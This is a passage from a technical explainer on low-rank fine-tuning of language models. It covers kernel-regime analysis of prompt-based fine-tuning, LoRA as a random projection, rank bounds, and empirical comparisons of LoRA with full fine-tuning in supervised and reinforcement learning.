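- The relative change in the kernel's entries averaged less than 2.

The last threshold is very loose, since it lets an average entry change by up to twice its original size. By these criteria, the kernel could solve 12 of the 14 tasks, and eight of them consistently showed kernel behaviour. The table gives accuracies with 64 examples per class for three of the clearest successes and the five tasks that consistently failed.

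| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Kernel behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 89.7% | 89.2% | yes |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6% | 86.4% | yes |
| CR (product reviews) | 94.3% | 93.7% | yes |
| MPQA (opinion phrases) | 84.8% | 81.2% | no |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8% | 67.3% | no |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7% | 60.4% | no |
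| SNLI (the same, for image captions) | 77.3% | 65.5% | no |
| TREC (types of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% | no |

Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts for the failures. The TREC prompt adds only a colon, and joining two sentences with "Maybe", as in MNLI and SNLI, gives ungrammatical text. MPQA examples are often only one or two words long and fit poorly with "It was". Prompts clearly matter, because replacing them with a new output layer widened the kernel's deficit on some tasks from about 3 percentage points to as much as 16.

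Prompts do not fully explain when the kernel succeeds. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa already did much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed. It was near chance on QNLI and on RTE, a similar task, yet the kernel could often solve both. The argument about χ would suggest the reverse.

### LoRA as a random projection

Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, in 2021. It freezes a pretrained m × n matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices:

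W + BA,  where B is m × r and A is r × n

Training changes only B and A. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so at first the network computes exactly what it did before. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, this leaves 131,072 parameters to train instead of 16.8 million.

Malladi and colleagues use the kernel to explain why so few numbers may be enough. As long as B is close to zero, changing A has almost no effect, so only B learns. With incoming activations h and backward signal g, the gradient of the output for B is g(Ah)ᵀ instead of the usual ghᵀ. For examples i and j, the layer's contribution to the kernel therefore changes as follows:

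full fine-tuning: (gᵢ · gⱼ)(hᵢ · hⱼ)

LoRA: (gᵢ · gⱼ)(Ahᵢ · Ahⱼ)

The random matrix A maps each h to r numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this projection roughly preserves inner products if r is large enough. The two kernels are then nearly equal, and in the kernel regime the trained functions are too.

How large r has to be is a weak point of the argument. For N examples, and vectors of length at most one, the probability that any kernel entry is off by more than ε is at most

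4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4)

With N = 32 and ε = 0.1, this bound falls below 1 only when r exceeds about 3,700, nearly five times RoBERTa-base's width of 768. Even ε = 0.5 requires a rank of 267, whereas LoRA users typically choose ranks between 8 and 64. LoRA did better in the 2022 experiments than the bound suggests. With 64 examples per class, its accuracy was within one percentage point of full fine-tuning on all six tasks. With 16 examples per class, however, it was 5 points behind on QNLI.

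The argument also gives the weights that LoRA should reach. If the two kernels agree, the outer products get the same coefficients, so

LoRA update = (full update) × AᵀA

Multiplying the full update by AᵀA does not give its best low-rank approximation. For n = 768 and r = 16, the multiplication increases the Frobenius norm about sevenfold, yet the full and low-rank updates change the outputs on the training data by about the same amount. The low rank comes from the random matrix A and gives no information about the task.

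### A low-rank solution exists

In practice A learns as well. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, let both factors train while still assuming that the network is linear in the update. With N examples and K outputs, the training loss then depends on the update only through KN numbers, each a linear function of it. They prove that if the loss is convex in the outputs and has a minimum, some minimiser has a rank r with

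r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN

This holds with or without a nuclear-norm penalty. The proof counts dimensions:

1. Write an optimal update of rank r as uvᵀ, with the two factors balanced. Stack u on top of v to form a matrix Q with r columns, and let Z = QQᵀ. The upper right block of Z is the update, and its trace is twice the update's nuclear norm.
2. Consider changing Z by tQSQᵀ, where t is a number and S is a symmetric r × r matrix. S has r(r + 1)/2 free entries.
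3. Keeping all the outputs fixed imposes KN linear equations on S. If S has more free entries than that, some nonzero S satisfies them all.
4. For small t, both +t and −t give a valid Z. If the change affected the trace, one of the two would lower the penalty at no cost, which is impossible at an optimum. So every valid Z along this line is optimal.
5. Follow the line until one of the positive eigenvalues of Z reaches zero. The rank has now fallen, and the procedure can start again. It stops only once r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

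With 32 examples and two outputs, there are 64 equations. At rank 11, S has 66 free entries, more than the number of equations, so its rank can be reduced. At rank 10 it has only 55, so the argument can't reduce the rank further, but it shows that a solution of rank at most 10 exists. If several matrices are trained together, the proof treats them as blocks of one large matrix, so each has rank at most 10 in that solution.

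For a transformer, this bound is tighter than the one implied by the outer-product form of the update. A layer processes every token separately, so one example contributes as many outer products as it has tokens. Thirty-two examples of 50 tokens contribute 1,600 outer products, which is more than the width of RoBERTa-base, so counting outer products puts no limit on the rank. Jang and colleagues count outputs instead, and there are still only 64 of them.

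However, the theorem is uninformative for ordinary language modelling because its bound on the rank depends on the number of outputs. A model that chooses among 50,000 tokens has 50,000 outputs at each position, so 10,000 positions give a bound of about 31,600, far more than the width of any layer in the models discussed here.

A second theorem concerns whether training can find an optimal update. LoRA's loss is not convex in the two factors, so gradient descent could get stuck at a spurious local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss although better solutions exist. Jang and colleagues prove that, for almost every tiny perturbation of the loss, there are no spurious local minima if r(r + 1)/2 > KN, which in the example means LoRA rank 11 or higher. The theorem does not cover the unperturbed loss that people use, and it does not bound training time.

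They tested this by fine-tuning a linearised RoBERTa-base on six of the tasks from Malladi and colleagues, with 32 examples each. In most of these runs, they trained only the query and value matrices of the last layer. LoRA reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning, but more slowly at lower ranks. They also compared LoRA on linearised and ordinary networks. The linearised networks were 87.0% accurate on images of bean leaves and 73.7% on speech, compared with 86.2% and 74.7% for the ordinary ones. At least on these small data sets, being able to leave the kernel regime made little difference to accuracy.

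A third result bounds the loss on new data. With suitable weight decay, it exceeds that of the best possible update ΔW\* by at most about

(8R√K/√N) × (nuclear norm of ΔW\*) × (2 + √log(1/η))

with probability 1 − η, where R bounds the Frobenius norm of each output's gradient. For 32 examples, two outputs and 95% confidence, this is 7.5R times the nuclear norm, so it is informative only if the required update is very small. Rank does not appear in the bound. The proof replaces the nuclear norm with the Frobenius norm, which is never larger, so the same reasoning would give a minimum-norm update an equally good guarantee. It does not show that low rank helps generalisation.

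### Why ordinary fine-tuning need not find it

The existence theorem does not determine which of the many solutions training reaches. In the kernel regime, gradient descent on the full matrix finds the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which can have a higher rank than necessary, as in the earlier matrix completion example.

A single training example shows the difference. Suppose the gradient of the output for a 2 × 2 matrix is the identity, and the output must rise by 2. Any update whose diagonal entries sum to 2 fits the example. The theorem guarantees that a rank-one solution exists, such as the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0. But gradient descent reaches the identity matrix, which has rank 2. Both updates have nuclear norm 2, so a nuclear-norm penalty does not favour either one. If the gradient's diagonal entries differ slightly, the penalty favours a rank-one update, as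 in the earlier diagonal model, while gradient descent still reaches an update of rank 2.

LoRA is biased toward low rank for reasons that don't apply to full fine-tuning. Its factorised form caps the rank of the update at r, and weight decay on the factors A and B acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as it does for the matrix products inside attention layers. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, "full fine-tuning" also used an explicit nuclear-norm penalty, so its agreement with LoRA is not evidence about the rank that ordinary fine-tuning reaches.

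### Supervised fine-tuning

Direct measurements suggest that this rank is high. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code and counted how many singular values were needed to reach 90% of each update's squared Frobenius norm. After 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, and it grew with more data. It was higher in the MLP blocks than in the attention layers.

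In one query matrix, the update needed about 2,000 of its 4,096 singular values to reach 90%. Pure noise would need about 2,090, or 51%, by the density used earlier for square random matrices. Biderman and colleagues also found that adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix produces similar spectra. The count therefore doesn't show whether the update uses 2,000 directions or uses a few and scatters small random changes over the rest.

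LoRA's performance is a better test of how many directions fine-tuning needs. The table gives the best scores on a programming test (HumanEval) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, while instruction tuning used about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, repeated several times.

| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
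|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 63.4% | 64.2% |

At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction tuning but not on continued pretraining. Lower ranks did worse on code instructions, where LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues measured the rank of the updates from full fine-tuning only for continued pretraining, so their rank in instruction tuning remains unknown.

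A year later, *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, found lower ranks sufficient under better conditions. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. On typical instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRA followed it at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. This is consistent with the results of Biderman and colleagues, who found the largest gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning on their largest data sets.

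To match full fine-tuning, LoRA had to cover the MLP blocks, which contain most of the weights. Applying it only to the attention layers worked less well than applying it only to the MLP blocks, even with about the same number of trainable weights. Thinking Machines explain this with the kernel, which sums gradient products over all weights, so the largest layers usually contribute most. LoRA can behave like full fine-tuning only if it covers the layers that contribute most to this sum.

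Another of their results does not fit that explanation. On a small reasoning data set, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. If the two methods had the same fixed kernel and matching learning rates, they would learn the same function at any batch size. The gap must come from the product BA, whose factors change each other's gradients once both have moved.

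### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes its own answers, and training makes answers with a higher reward more likely. On mathematics problems, for example, the reward can depend only on whether the final answer is correct. Thinking Machines found that rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this setting.

They had expected this because a reward carries little information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most about 320,000 bits if each attempt is simply right or wrong. Rank-one LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million trainable weights, which is ample capacity for that much information. But ample capacity doesn't guarantee that a rank-one update will work, since a single bit could, in principle, select between two full-rank updates that no rank-one update can imitate. The argument therefore makes the result plausible, but it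 took the experiment to establish it.

Full fine-tuning can produce updates that are far from low-rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined ten models and seven training algorithms. Only 5–30% of the weights changed noticeably, but the updates to almost all matrices were nearly full-rank. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 70–95% of weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning, compared with 5–15% in supervised fine-tuning.

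A sparse update can have full rank. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, for example, has full rank although 99.9% of its entries are zero. *GeoRA* (2026) similarly finds that the singular values of sparse random matrices fall off as slowly as those of dense ones.

Rounding could even turn a low-rank update into a sparse, high-rank one. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% of the weight. If training adds a small rank-one matrix, most entries may round back to their old values while a scattered minority move to the next value the format can store. The resulting change is sparse and probably has a high rank. I don't know how much of the measured rank comes from rounding.

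Later work has looked at the largest singular values instead of the rank. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that in the middle and later layers of vision-language models, the singular values of the update fall off more steeply after reinforcement learning than after an earlier training stage. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) reports that the leading singular value's share of the squared Frobenius norm rises early in training. This share is larger with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so the training method accounts for part of it.

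*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also reports that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from the leading, rank-one component of the update, even though the effective rank stays substantial and this component does not hold most of the squared norm. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) fits a straight line to the rank-one components of early updates and extrapolates it to predict later weights. It reports that the discarded components do not contribute to task performance.

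The same paper describes other work in which both the weights and the outputs changed almost linearly during this kind of training. This would happen in the kernel regime as long as the training signal hardly changed, because the weights would then move steadily along a fixed gradient. But almost linear change is weak evidence for the kernel regime, since the gradient could also keep its direction while the kernel changes.

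### How both updates can work equally well

One direction can account for nearly all of a full-rank update's effect. Suppose an update to a layer of width 1,000 is the sum of a rank-one matrix with singular value 1 and random noise with singular values between 0 and 0.2.

| Property of the whole update | Value |
|---|---|
| Rank | 1,000 |
| Effective rank | about 790 |
| Stable rank | about 11 |
| Rank-one part's share of the squared Frobenius norm | 9% |

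For an input whose activations h and backward signal g are unit vectors along the rank-one part, the output changes by gᵀΔWh to first order. The rank-one part contributes 1 to this change, and the noise typically contributes only about 0.003, because its entries are small and mostly cancel. A rank-one LoRA update could therefore produce almost the same change in output, although it would leave out 91% of the full update's squared norm.

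This cancellation depends on the small components being unrelated to the task. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, the rank-one part was too weak to have its effect until the researchers scaled it up. If the other components were pure noise, removing them would not have weakened the effect, so they probably also pushed the outputs in a useful direction. The paper suggests that they support safety and robustness, but that is much harder to establish than their effect on test scores.

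Even without noise, very different updates can fit the training data. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's 64 outputs impose only 64 conditions on a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries. The random-projection argument gives two updates that satisfy such conditions about equally well, although one has several times the norm of the other.

Updates that perform equally well on a new task can still affect performance on other tasks differently. Biderman and colleagues tested models' general knowledge and common sense after instruction tuning on code. The fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) confirms that LoRA usually forgets less, even when both methods fit the new task equally well.

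The same paper finds that LoRA can add "intruder dimensions", leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the original ones. This is unsurprising given random matrix theory, because an update concentrated in a few directions crosses the threshold for a visible spike sooner than one spread over thousands. At high learning rates, LoRA models with many intruder dimensions forgot more than fully fine-tuned ones.

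*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared Qwen models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning barely rotated the leading singular vectors of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning distorted them. A full-rank update can therefore leave the main structure of a matrix almost intact, even though a low-rank update can add a prominent new direction to it.
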